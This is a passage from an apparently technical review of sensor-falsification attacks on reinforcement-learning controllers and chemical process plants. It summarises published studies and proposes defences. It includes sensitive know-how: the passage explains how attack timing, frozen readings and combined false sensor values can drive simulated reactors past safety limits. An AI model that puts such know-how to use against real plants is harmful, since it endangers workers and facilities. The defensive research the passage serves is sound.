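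In the small tank from the earlier examples, this omission would lead an attacker to miss an attack that works. Suppose the reward is −1 for crossing the limit 10 degrees above the setpoint and 0 otherwise, and the attacker may lower each reading by up to 22 degrees. One false reading can warm the water by at most 0.6 degrees, after which the policy brings it back. An attacker who judges each false reading separately therefore has no reason to start unless the water is already within about half a degree of the limit. The equation above also includes the later steps. Lowering each reading by up to 22 degrees is enough to keep the heater at full power until the water reaches the limit, which takes about 18 seconds.

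One defence of the short-sighted approach, given in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022), is that learning an optimal attack takes time and attackers usually can't access the training environment. The paper also proves that the attacker doesn't need the actions' long-term values if the policy is optimal, in the sense that its action probabilities follow from those values. Pushing the probabilities as far as possible from what they would be with correct readings does equally well at each state. But those values assume that the policy receives correct readings from the next step on, so the proof doesn't help in the tank example.

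The sequential model applies wherever in the loop the attacker acts. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends it to an attacker who can interfere several times within one step, for example with both the state and the observation. The attacker only has to keep track of what has already happened in that step.

The formal models are still narrow in two ways. First, the budget applies to each state separately, and only because of this can the equation treat each step's choice as unrestricted by earlier ones. To model an attacker who may falsify 20 readings in total, the state would have to include how many the attacker has left.

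Second, the models' safety bounds leave out the dynamics that the equation includes. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst attack can reduce the total reward by at most

$$2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\,D,$$

where R_max is the size of the largest possible reward for one step and D is the largest share of the policy's action probabilities that a false reading can shift. With a γ of 0.99, the factor in front of R_max D is about 19,800. But the total discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100 times R_max, so no attack can cost more than 200 times R_max. The bound is useful only if false readings shift less than about 1% of the probability. Russo and Proutiere's bound is about as loose. Like the safety bound from Liu and colleagues, neither distinguishes a slow tank from a balanced broom.

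### How much planning adds

Russo and Proutiere compared learned attacks with a gradient method on small physical simulations. In Cartpole, a policy balances a pole on a moving cart. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. At an ε of 0.05, the gradient method reduced the performance of DQN policies in Cartpole by 5% on average, and the learned attack reduced it by 17%. In the version of MountainCar with continuous commands, the losses were 1.5% with the gradient method and 11% with the learned attack. In the landing simulation LunarLander, the gradient method slightly improved performance, while the learned attack reduced it by 12%.

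The continuous policies were harder to disturb than the discrete ones. At an ε of 0.07, the learned attack reduced performance by 30% in the discrete version of MountainCar and by 13% in the continuous one. Russo and Proutiere suggest that the training method for continuous commands produces smoother policies. This is plausible, but the two versions also differ in their commands and rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness.

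Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the clearest numbers in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They attacked policies for four bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. Forward motion earns most of the reward. The table shows the average reward over 50 runs. For a given body, every attack had the same limit on perturbation size at each step.

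| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true readings | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| largest change in command at each step | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| guided by estimated future reward | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| learned over whole runs | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |

Changing the command as much as possible at every step was far from the most damaging attack. An attack guided by an estimate of future reward did much more damage, and in Hopper and Walker2d it came close to the learned attack. In HalfCheetah and Ant, this value-guided attack brought the body nearly to a halt, while the learned attack, which plans over whole runs, made it run backwards. The comparison somewhat favours the attacks in the last two rows, because Zhang and colleagues tried many settings for each and reported the most damaging.

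The choice of attack can also decide whether a defence seems to work. Zhang and colleagues tested policies trained to respond smoothly to small changes in their readings. The learned attack reduced the smooth Ant policy's reward from 4,292 on true readings to 2,511. Under the attack that changes the command most, the reward was 4,662, so an engineer who ran only that test would conclude that the policy was immune.

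These results also complicate the earlier point that memory can prolong the effect of a false reading. Memory alone didn't protect the policies. In Ant, the worst result for a recurrent policy with ordinary training was −513, compared with 3,765 for one that was trained against a learned attacker and also made smooth. A policy with memory can compare a reading with earlier ones and discount it if it doesn't fit, but it apparently has to learn this from false readings during training.

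### Looking ahead with a model of the plant

A learned attack needs many practice runs, but an attacker with a model of the plant can predict the effects of a false reading. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Weng and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to continuous commands. The attacker learns a model that predicts the next state from the present state and command, then uses it to look for false readings that are predicted to bring the simulated body closer to a chosen failure state. In four simulated domains (Cartpole, Fish, Walker and Humanoid), this lowered performance more than attacks without a model and was better at driving the bodies into unsafe states. This aim is closer to a plant's safety problem than lowering a score, because the attacker chooses a specific state that must not occur.

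Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared short-sighted and look-ahead attacks that altered the commands rather than the readings. These alterations are the w in the stability bound from the previous section, so the policy slope doesn't limit them. The short-sighted attack had a fixed budget b for each step. The look-ahead attack had a total budget B for a window of H steps, could divide it unevenly, and replanned after each step with what was left. Lee and colleagues set b to B/H so that both attacks had the same total budget over the window.

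The main example was LunarLander, with total budgets of 3, 4 and 5 and windows of five and ten steps. With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack reduced the reward. With a budget of 5 over the same window, the short-sighted attack had a visible effect and the look-ahead attack had a severe one. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attacks. The advantage of looking ahead shrank at high budgets, where both attacks did about as much damage as they could.

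The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of foresight. With a total budget of 3 over five steps, the short-sighted attack could change each command by at most 0.6, while the look-ahead attack could use the whole 3 on one step. Some of the look-ahead attack's advantage may therefore come from making larger changes at fewer steps. Its simulated runs also follow the policy's unaltered commands, so each plan predicts where the craft would go without the attack. The plans account for the deviation the attack has caused only when they are recomputed from the new state. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the distribution of a budget over time matters, but weaker evidence about planned accumulation of deviations.

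In one run under attack, the simulated craft landed, took off again and hovered until the run ended. It lost reward by burning fuel but didn't crash. An attack designed to cause a crash might have used its budget differently.

Planning ahead doesn't always make an attack more damaging. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) used a learned model to simulate several steps and chose false readings that would take the body as far as possible from its predicted path. Against policies trained to resist attack, this did about as much damage as the one-step attack that changes the command most. The paper suggests that aiming to make the policy fail would work better. An attack that maximises deviation may waste much of its budget, because a large deviation can be harmless if it leads away from the limit.

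### Attack strength that depends on the state

Recent work uses the plant's dynamics in different ways, and often predicts only a short time ahead. Fan and colleagues' 2026 attack on simulated cars and drones uses a model that predicts a single step. They learn this model from recorded demonstrations and restart the search for a false reading at every control step. Predicting one step ahead was enough to cause many violations in their tasks, where a wrong command quickly affects the vehicle's speed.

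Defenders have also begun to use longer predictions. *Dynamics Model Based Adversarial Training For Competitive Reinforcement Learning* trains policies against attacks that account for several predicted steps, because attacks based only on the current step had worked well in single-agent tasks but less well in two-player games. The policies became considerably more robust in four simulated contests.

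Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that falsifications compound along a trajectory. A training attack with the same strength everywhere may be harmless in one place and make the task impossible in another. In their example, the policy can recover from severe falsification on open ground, but it can't cross a narrow bridge if its readings there are useless, however long it trains.

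They therefore limit the attack so that, from any state, the best policy adapted to it can still earn at least the worst-case reward plus a fraction α of the gap between the worst case and normal operation. For example, if normal operation earns 100 from some state, the strongest attack reduces this to 20, and α is 0.3, then the best adapted policy must still be able to earn at least 44. In larger tasks, a trained network estimates how much reward would remain achievable at each attack strength, and the method uses these estimates to choose the strength. With intermediate values of α, the resulting policies withstood a wider range of falsifications than policies trained at one fixed strength or at random strengths, and they still performed well on true readings.

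Schott and colleagues also describe other ways to restrain training attacks, including limits on how the attack changes over time and a 2025 method that controls when the attack acts. All of these are meant to train better policies. The reward-preserving rule guarantees only that some policy could still do reasonably well, not that the policy currently in use is safe. But it replaces a single ε for all states with a limit that depends on how much room there is to recover. For a tank, a training attack could be strong near the setpoint and weaker near the shutdown temperature.

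### Applying the results to plants

Timing should matter in plants as it does in games. In Pong, a false picture does the most harm when too little time remains to move the paddle back, and the same reasoning applies to any plant that is close to its limit and slow to correct. Dead time moves the critical moment earlier. If a heater's commands take 10 seconds to reach the water, the controller must send its last useful correction at least 10 seconds before the water would cross the limit.

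Dead time also makes an attack that looks only one step ahead ineffective. With readings every second and a delay of 10 seconds, a command has no effect on the temperature until 11 steps later. If a model predicts only the next temperature, every false reading would therefore appear equally harmless. A safety test based on such a model could pass a controller that an attack planned over more steps would push over the limit.

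The 25% figure doesn't carry over to the small tank, where the effect of false readings depends on how they are grouped. Suppose the policy slope has magnitude 5 and a quarter of all readings are 10 degrees too low. If every fourth reading is false, the water temperature rises at most 2.3 degrees above the setpoint. If the false readings come in blocks of 25 seconds, separated by 75 seconds of true readings, it rises 6.5 degrees. The budget, the number of false readings and the policy are the same in both cases. In Pong, grouping matters less than whether a false picture coincides with the ball's arrival.

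Some practical obstacles that attackers face in games are smaller in slow plants. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* notes that falsifying every step is difficult in the physical world. This is true for an attacker who has to change what a camera sees, but much less so for one who already controls the signal from a thermometer. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) found that one method computed its false inputs too slowly to apply them to the states that immediately followed. At 15 decisions a second, an attacker has 67 milliseconds to calculate each false input. The larger heated tank sends a reading once a minute, which leaves about 900 times as long.

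## Experiments in simulated control tasks: following one perturbation over time

Most of the attacks in games falsified readings repeatedly, so the scores combine the effect of each new error with the remaining effects of earlier ones. To see whether a loop damps or amplifies an error, researchers can disturb a simulated plant once and compare its path with that of an undisturbed copy. The standard measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two nearby paths separate.

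### The Lyapunov exponent

If two paths start a distance e₀ apart and are a distance e_t apart after t steps, the exponent over that time is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{e_t}{e_0}.$$

If the gap grows from 0.001 to 0.0074 in 20 steps, the ratio is 7.4 and its natural logarithm is 2, so the exponent λ is 0.1 per step and the gap doubles about every seven steps. The gap shrinks when λ is negative. In a linear loop with one variable, λ is ln|a − bK|, which is −0.062 per second for the small tank with a policy slope of magnitude 5. For an integrating plant under a fixed command, λ is zero.

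The exponent is strictly defined for infinitely small gaps followed for an infinitely long time. A simulated gap soon stops growing because two walking robots can only differ so much in posture. The usual remedy is to measure the gap every few steps, rescale it to its original size without changing its direction, and continue the simulation. If the gap changes by factors of 4, 0.5 and 3 over three blocks of ten steps, the exponent is ln(6)/30, or about 0.06 per step. This average is positive even though the loop damped the error in the middle block. An exponent therefore describes typical behaviour along a path, whereas incremental stability limits the gap between any two paths.

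### Seven tasks and three training methods

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) reports exponents measured for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. SAC and TD3 train a network that turns the current state into a command. Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the plant, trains its policy on that model's predictions, and keeps a memory between steps.

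The seven tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated mechanical systems. Pointmass (steering a small mass), Cartpole Balance, and Cartpole Swingup (where the pole starts out hanging down) each have four state variables. The other four tasks each have 18. In three of these, a two-legged walker must stand, walk or run, and in the fourth, a two-legged "cheetah" must run.

For each combination of method and task, Young and Pugeault trained three policies from different random seeds and tested each from 20 starting states. They displaced the state by 10⁻⁴ in each of its dimensions and followed the displacements for 1,000 steps, rescaling them every ten steps. The simulations had no randomness, so any separation came from the displacement. For comparison, they ran each task with a controller that did nothing.

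Without control, the exponent was zero in every task. In the three simple tasks, SAC and TD3 gave negative exponents, so small displacements faded, while Dreamer V3 gave positive ones. In the walker and cheetah tasks, all three methods gave positive exponents. In one SAC example, changing the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees either way led to clearly different rewards after about 50 steps.

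Young and Pugeault attribute the negative exponents to the rewards in the simple tasks, which favour holding the system in one place. Dreamer's policies also collected those rewards, but they kept circling within a small high-reward region without settling at one point. With the same plant and reward, the training method determined whether errors faded, which is probably the study's most useful result for someone choosing a plant controller.

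*Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also found a difference between simple and complex mechanics, with small negative exponents for a reaching arm, a pendulum and a cartpole, and large positive ones for carts and arms with two or three swinging links. Those figures are averages over policies from three training methods, so they don't show how much the method mattered.

For the walking and running tasks, zero is about the best any policy could achieve, because the state includes how far the robot has travelled, and the policy doesn't receive that number in the standard versions of these tasks. If a robot starts a millimetre ahead, the policy therefore can't detect the difference and correct it.

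### From a false reading to a disturbed state

Young and Pugeault disturbed the true state in these tests and gave the policy correct readings throughout. A false reading does the reverse, but after one step it has also disturbed the state:

$$e_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\pi(s_t+d_t)\big) - f\big(s_t,\pi(s_t)\big), \qquad |e_{t+1}| \approx B\,K\,|d_t|.$$

K is the size of the policy slope, and B is how far one unit of command moves the state in one step. After the perturbation, the readings are correct, and the deviation grows or shrinks as it would after any other displacement of the same size and direction.

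Suppose K is 5, B is 0.002 and one reading is wrong by 0.01. The deviation one step later is 10⁻⁴, the size that Young and Pugeault used. Dreamer V3's average exponent in the task Walker Walk was 0.1614, and at that rate the deviation reaches 1 after

$$\frac{\ln 10^4}{0.1614} \approx 57 \text{ steps}.$$

A step in the standard walker tasks lasts 25 milliseconds, so this takes about 1.4 seconds. By then the deviation is too large for the formula to be reliable, but the two robots are in visibly different postures.

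A sensor error ten times smaller would delay this by only 14 steps. In the tank, the same reduction makes the deviation ten times smaller permanently. In a chaotic loop, a more accurate sensor or a flatter policy mostly just delays the deviation's growth for a short time, unless the flatter policy also lowers the exponent.

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which a gap grows by a factor of 2.7, which is about six steps for this walker. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless, but a forecast that starts from a very accurate measurement stays useful for several times longer.

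The conversion from reading to state is unreliable for large false readings, because the local slope K provides little information about their effect. It also leaves out Dreamer V3's memory, which stores information from each reading, so displacing only the plant's state doesn't reproduce the error that a false reading would leave in that memory.

### What chaos means for a safety limit

Dreamer V3 earned 949 of a possible 1,000 points in Walker Walk, although small deviations doubled about every four steps. Two simulated robots can be completely out of step with each other and both walk well. A positive exponent therefore doesn't show that the policy fails at its task or that the plant will cross a limit.

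Young and Pugeault use the sum of all the exponents to separate chaotic loops from unstable ones. The sum gives the rate at which a small cloud of nearby states changes in volume. They class a loop as chaotic if the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative. In such a loop, the cloud stretches in at least one direction, but its volume shrinks and it stays within a limited region.

All the trained policies with positive exponents fell into this class, but a negative sum doesn't guarantee that the motion stays in a limited region. For example, suppose a linear plant has two variables, one of which grows by 10% per step while the other halves. The exponents are 0.095 and −0.693, so their sum is negative, but the first variable grows without limit. An engineer would need separate evidence that the motion stays bounded and that the bound lies inside the safety limit.

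Chaos in the tank might be harmless. With readings every second, a policy slope steeper than about 200 would make small deviations grow and change sign at each step. But if the command can move by at most 60 from neutral, it can change the water temperature by at most 0.6 degrees in a second. Water that starts near the setpoint would jitter unpredictably within about 0.6 degrees of it, well inside a margin of 10, though the valve would wear out sooner.

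Young and Pugeault also calculated exponents for the reward. These were negative in the three simple tasks, so the rewards converged even though Dreamer's states didn't. In the walker and cheetah tasks they were positive. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of a single initial displacement in Walker Walk, a SAC policy that did well on average received much less reward at some sizes than at others. They conclude that worst-case performance can't be guaranteed in such a loop. That seems right for these walkers, because the bounded region apparently includes poor gaits, but a positive exponent alone doesn't imply it.

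The effect of a small disturbance on total reward also depends on the discount. The deviation grows by a factor of e^λ per step, while the weight on each reward shrinks by a factor of γ. Young and Pugeault cite a theorem by Wang, Herbert and Gao that says the total reward can become a fractal function of the policy's parameters when λ exceeds −ln γ, which is 0.01 for a γ of 0.99. The guaranteed upper bound on the change in reward is then proportional to the size of the parameter change raised to the power −ln γ/λ. When λ is 0.1614, this power is 0.062, so making the parameter change 1,000 times smaller reduces the bound by a factor of only 1.5. The theorem is about changes to the policy, but the effect of a disturbed state also depends on how fast the deviation grows relative to the discounting.

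None of these exponents should be applied to a process plant. A walker's feet hit the ground, and a foot that lands slightly early immediately changes the forces on the whole body. Heating a tank involves no such sudden contacts, and a self-regulating plant removes part of any deviation on its own. Dreamer's result in the simple tasks may well apply to a plant, however, because the exponent there was zero with a controller that did nothing, and the trained policy made it positive.

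### Training for a lower exponent

To make Dreamer V3 less chaotic, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to its training. Dreamer's model of the plant is partly random, so it can produce several plausible futures from the same starting point. They had the model generate three futures and penalised the policy for the variance among the predicted states and among the model's internal states. The penalty therefore favours commands that keep the futures close together.

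| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, with penalty | Reward, standard | Change in reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | +1.3% |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | −0.8% |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | +10.9% |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | −1.2% |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | +0.2% |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | +8.1% |
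| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | −8.5% |

Only Pointmass changed from amplifying errors to damping them. In Walker Stand, the doubling time rose from about 4 to 11 steps. The improvement in Walker Walk was modest. The deviation in the earlier example would take 66 steps to reach 1 instead of 57. In Cartpole Swingup, the exponent went up. The clearest drawback was an 8.5% loss of reward in Cheetah Run, while reward rose by more than 1% in three tasks. With three training seeds per task, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

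Young and Pugeault then falsified the readings themselves by adding random noise to every observation. The penalty improved performance in four of six tasks and made little difference in Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. These results don't match the changes in the exponents. Walker Stand had the largest fall in its exponent of the six but no clear gain in reward under noise, while Cartpole Swingup improved despite a higher exponent. The penalty seems to help with noisy sensors, but perhaps for reasons that the exponent doesn't capture. As in the tank, a test with random noise is weak evidence about the effect of a lasting error in one direction.

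Young and Pugeault acknowledge that if the learned model predicts the plant badly, the spread among its predicted futures may be a poor measure of how real deviations grow. Young's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos* (2026), presents the penalty as a tuneable trade-off between task performance and predictability.

*GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), a later method, reduces exponents much further. It runs a trained policy from 128 starting states and keeps the run with the highest reward as a reference path. It then trains the policy further, replacing the original task reward with one that is highest when the next observation matches the next point on that path.

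With SAC policies for the walker and a simulated humanoid, the exponents fell from a range of 0.04 to 0.21 to a range of 0.003 to 0.011. In Humanoid Walk, the exponent fell from 0.192 to 0.0034, so a perturbation took about 200 steps to double instead of under 4. All the exponents stayed positive, but a walking robot's exponent can't go much below zero. Rewards hardly changed for the walker and rose by an average of 9% for the humanoid, which fell over less often.

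The results were less consistent with PPO, another common training method. In Walker Walk, the exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053, a difference within the margin of error, and the average reward fell from 961 to 904. In the humanoid tasks, the PPO policies had low exponents from the start, around 0.01, but they scored only 12 to 84 out of 1,000, and the further training reduced that to between 4 and 13. These low exponents have little value because the policies fail at the task. A humanoid that scores this low is presumably on the ground most of the time, where disturbances have little chance to grow.

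Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos to rewards that leave part of the state unconstrained. The standard reward for Humanoid Walk depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the movement of the arms and legs doesn't directly affect it. A process controller might have the same weakness if its reward covered only the product's quality and left an internal temperature free to drift. Following a reference path constrains every observed variable, but this remedy may not work from starting states far from the path, or when the observations leave out part of the plant's state.

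### Intermittent errors and an agent's memory

The 2026 benchmark ARB4WM tests whether errors persist in an agent's memory by varying when the false readings arrive. Zhang and colleagues tested four Dreamer-type agents, which combine each camera image of the plant with a memory of earlier images. The full benchmark has 20 simulated tasks, half robot manipulation and half from the DeepMind Control Suite. The timing tests used four Control Suite tasks.

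In the sparse tests, the researchers falsified every second, fourth or sixth image. In further tests, they falsified every image, only those in the first half of a run, or only those in the second half. They used five ways of choosing the false image, each aimed at a different part of the agent, such as its choice of command, its estimate of future reward or its memory. Random noise served as a baseline.

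The score is the average reward over a range of per-step budgets, with a maximum of 1. The range includes a budget of zero, so even an agent that earned no reward under any attack would score about 0.16. The table shows the results for two of the agents, averaged over the five attacks.

| Falsified images | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| first half of the run | 0.712 | 0.637 |
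| second half of the run | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| every second | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| every fourth | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| every sixth | 0.953 | 0.928 |
| every sixth, random noise | 0.962 | 0.954 |

If the last row approximates undisturbed performance, falsifying every second image caused half as much loss as falsifying every image. Falsifying every fourth image caused only 6 to 11% as much, and every sixth 2 to 5%. Zhang and colleagues infer that one true image between two false ones isn't enough for the memory to recover, but that three or more largely correct it.

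The inference is reasonable, but the steep drop may come partly from the task. In a memory that fades at a constant rate, the average error is proportional to the number of false images, so falsifying a quarter as many images would produce a quarter of the error. The loss of reward fell by much more than that. Perhaps small errors barely reduce the reward in these tasks, and the damage begins only when errors arrive fast enough to build up.

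Falsifying the first half of a run did more harm than falsifying the second, although the number of false images was the same. The researchers attribute this to errors that stay in the agent's memory after the attack stops. But the plant's physical state also carries over. If a robot falls over during the first half, it starts the second half on the ground and loses reward there even if the agent's memory is correct. The start of a run is also often the hardest part, for example when a pole still has to be swung up. To separate these effects, someone could return the simulated body to its undisturbed path halfway through the run while leaving the agent's memory as it is.

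The benchmark's mathematical explanation has the same gap. It expresses the change in the agent's output as a sum over earlier false images, each multiplied by factors that describe how the memory carries an error from one step to the next. This sum resembles the formula for the deviation in a linear loop, but it leaves out the route through the plant, in which a wrong command moves the body and so changes the next true image.

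Attacks on the memory weren't especially damaging. With every fourth image falsified, R2-Dreamer scored 0.953 under the attack that pushed its memory as far as possible from the correct state, about the same as under random noise (0.954). The attack on its estimate of future reward lowered the score to 0.890. Across the benchmark, with every image falsified, the memory attack was the most harmful in only 4 of 80 combinations of agent and task, compared with 32 for the attack on estimated future reward. Evidently, a large error in memory can have little effect on what the policy does.

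Researchers disagree about whether memory makes isolated errors worse. *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (2026), an earlier study by largely the same group as ARB4WM, describes an attack that uses an agent's memory to amplify a single false image's effect on later decisions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *CIVA* that DreamerV3's memory dilutes isolated, rapidly changing errors. Both could be true, since memory could make an error smaller but longer-lasting, as the averaging filter described earlier does.

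The results from Wang and colleagues fit the linear theory in one task and contradict it in another. In Walker Walk, adding one fixed pattern to every image reduced DreamerV3's reward by 23%, while an attack that chose a new false image at each step to change the command as much as possible reduced it by only 2%. In Pong, the fixed pattern reduced reward by 14% and the changing attack by 67%. Their own attack did slightly more damage in Walker Walk without smoothing over time. Each figure is an average of only five runs, but a steady error is clearly not the worst case for every agent with a memory. A test that used only constant sensor offsets would have made the Pong agent look much safer than it was.

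## Chemical plant simulations: steady operation, transients and setpoint changes

Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, froze the pressure reading of a simulated chemical reactor for ten hours. The effect ranged from negligible to a complete shutdown, depending on when the freeze began. In a linear loop, a given false reading causes the same deviation whenever it arrives, but timing matters in a chemical plant like this one because the plant is nonlinear, its margin changes, and a frozen reading becomes wrong much faster in a transient than in steady operation.

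### The margin during a setpoint change

Suppose an operator raises the setpoint of a temperature loop from 60 to 80 °C, and the safety limit is 85 °C. With time in minutes, the temperature y follows

$$\frac{d^2y}{dt^2} = \omega^2\,(r - m) - \omega\,\frac{dy}{dt}, \qquad \omega = 0.302,$$

where r is the setpoint and m the reading. The first term pushes the temperature towards the setpoint, and the second slows its movement. Together they give the loop a damping ratio of 0.5. The damping ratio, written ζ, describes how quickly a loop's swings die out. At 0 they never stop, and at 1 or above there is no overshoot. Below 1, a sudden setpoint change overshoots by the fraction

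$$e^{-\pi\zeta/\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}},$$

which is 0.163 here. The temperature therefore peaks at 80 + 0.163 × 20 = 83.3 °C, 12 minutes after the change. The margin is 25 degrees before the change and 5 degrees once the loop has settled, but only 1.7 degrees at the peak.

A false reading that raises the temperature by 3 °C is harmless once the loop has settled, because the temperature reaches only 83 °C, which is within the limit. At the peak of a transient, the same rise takes the temperature to about 86 °C, which exceeds the limit.

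In this loop, a reading that is 18 degrees too low for one minute causes a deviation of about 3 degrees. The deviation peaks four minutes after the false reading, so the worst time for the false reading is eight minutes after the setpoint change. That is when the temperature first reaches 80 °C, and in any loop of this form, a brief false reading does the most harm when the variable first reaches its new setpoint. The temperature crosses the limit if and only if the false reading arrives between about 4 and 12 minutes after the change. In the game experiments, attackers timed their attacks by how strongly the policy preferred one action. Here the critical period depends on the plant's dynamics, and a defender can calculate it before changing the setpoint.

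The operator can limit the effect of a false reading during a setpoint change by raising the setpoint steadily over 24 minutes, which reduces the overshoot from 3.3 degrees to 0.8. The false reading then raises the temperature to at most 83.8 °C, whenever it arrives, but the setpoint change is slower.

Nonlinearity can make timing matter more or less. Early in a large setpoint change, the heater may already be at full power, so a falsely low reading has no immediate effect. Chemical reactions tend to have the opposite effect, because their rate rises steeply with temperature. If a reaction doubles its rate every 10 degrees, a deviation from 80 to 83 °C speeds it up by 23%. At the peak of the setpoint change, the same 3-degree deviation brings the rate to about 55% above its value at 80 °C. If the reaction gives off heat, the deviation will grow beyond the 3 degrees that linear theory predicts.

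### Readings that freeze

Suppose the thermometer's signal stops four minutes after the setpoint change, when the temperature has reached 69 °C and is rising fastest, at 3.3 degrees a minute. The controller goes on using 69 °C, so the difference between setpoint and reading stays at 10.9 degrees. That is just enough to keep the temperature rising at the same rate, and it passes 85 °C in less than five minutes. If the signal stops after the temperature has settled at exactly 80 °C, the temperature stays there.

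Few readings freeze exactly at the setpoint. If a reading freezes at 79.5 °C, the temperature drifts upwards by about 0.15 degrees a minute and passes the limit after 40 minutes. As in the small tank, a constant error of the same size does far less harm, because it moves the temperature by only half a degree.

A frozen signal can also be harmless at first and dangerous later. If the reading freezes at 60 °C in steady operation and an operator raises the setpoint to 80 °C a day later, the temperature passes the limit seven minutes after the change. Checking that the signal is live before changing the setpoint would prevent this.

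### A slow reactor under conventional control

In *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems* (2009), Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues simulated a reactor that turns two gases, A and C, into a liquid product. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa and is unsafe above 3,000 kPa. Sensors measure the pressure, the production rate and the share of gas A in the vented gas. Three valves control two feeds and the vent, or purge. The controllers are proportional-integral (PI), which means they combine a fixed slope with integral action. Each simulation covered 40 hours, with interference from hour 10 to hour 30.

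When Huang and colleagues forced the pressure reading to zero, the controller shut the purge valve to raise the pressure, but the true pressure took about 20 hours to pass 3,000 kPa. They note that this gives operators enough time to notice and step in.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues forced the purge valve shut but left all the readings correct. The pressure rose to 2,900 kPa and stopped there, because the main feed controller also uses the pressure reading and reduced the feed as the pressure rose. The purge valve was also shut in the experiment with the false reading, but there the feed controller received a pressure of zero too, so it did not reduce the feed.

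Blocking a single sensor's signal had little effect in steady operation. Falsifying the production reading alone was not dangerous either. When it was forced to zero, the controller increased the feed, but the pressure controller opened the purge valve and kept the reactor safe, at a higher operating cost. Halving the production reading while freezing the pressure reading was dangerous. The halved reading caused a transient in which the feed and pressure rose, so the frozen pressure reading became badly wrong. The pressure controller kept acting on it, and the reactor passed 3,000 kPa "in a fairly short time".

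*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) repeated some of these tests on the same reactor model. The reactor crossed its limit after 18.6 hours when the pressure reading was zero, and after 13.2 hours when the reading was half its true value. The larger error need not act faster if both errors are enough to shut the purge valve completely, but this doesn't explain why it acted more slowly.

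They also blocked the pressure signal for 20 hours in each of 20 runs, and the pressure never exceeded 2,900 kPa. They conclude from this that protecting against falsified values matters more than protecting against blocked signals. The evidence supports that conclusion for steady operation, but it is weaker for a plant whose production rate often changes, given the earlier result with two sensors. Umsonst and Sandberg, who let their physical test system settle before each attack, describe steady-state behaviour as a common assumption in research on control-system security.

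### The Tennessee Eastman plant

The reactor in these two studies is a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993 as a challenge for control engineers. The full plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator that divides liquid from gas, a compressor that returns unused gas to the reactor, and a stripper that removes leftover ingredients from the product. It has 41 measurements and 12 actuators. It shuts down if the reactor exceeds 3,000 kPa or 175 °C, or if the liquid level in the reactor, separator or stripper gets too high or too low.

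Krotofil and Cárdenas used this full version, which they describe as much more nonlinear. They first held each reading at the lowest or highest value it reached in runs with a disturbance but no attack. Holding the pressure reading low led to shutdown after 8 hours, while holding the reactor temperature reading high led to shutdown after 0.3 hours. They attribute the difference partly to the reaction rate's exponential dependence on temperature and partly to how the control loops are set up. A high temperature reading makes the controller cool the reactor, which presumably slows the reaction and lets unreacted gas accumulate, since high pressure caused the shutdown.

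They also tested how well the plant recovers by falsifying the pressure reading for two hours, leaving it correct for eight, and repeating the cycle. Each time, the pressure returned to normal within three hours. With only one hour of correct readings between falsifications, the average pressure fell below normal, although the false readings were too low and should have raised it. In a slow linear tank, the deviations would build up instead. The pressure probably fell because the purge valve can lower it faster by opening than raise it by closing. Krotofil and Cárdenas report that the pressure reaches its upper limit only after hours with a low reading, but falls to a very low level when the reading is too high.

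Krotofil and colleagues measured how long the plant ran before shutting down when a sensor was blocked. Earlier sections took the figures of 39 minutes and 22 hours from this study. They simulated 50 runs for each case, randomly varying one feed's composition so that conditions in the plant kept changing. For each run, they found the lowest and highest values of a reading and froze the reading at one of them. The table gives average times to shutdown for some of the sensors.

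| Frozen sensor | At its lowest value | At its highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 1.3 hours | 0.65 hours |
| Feed of gas C | 1.1 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Stripper outflow | 1.9 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Reactor level | 2.4 hours | 2.7 hours |
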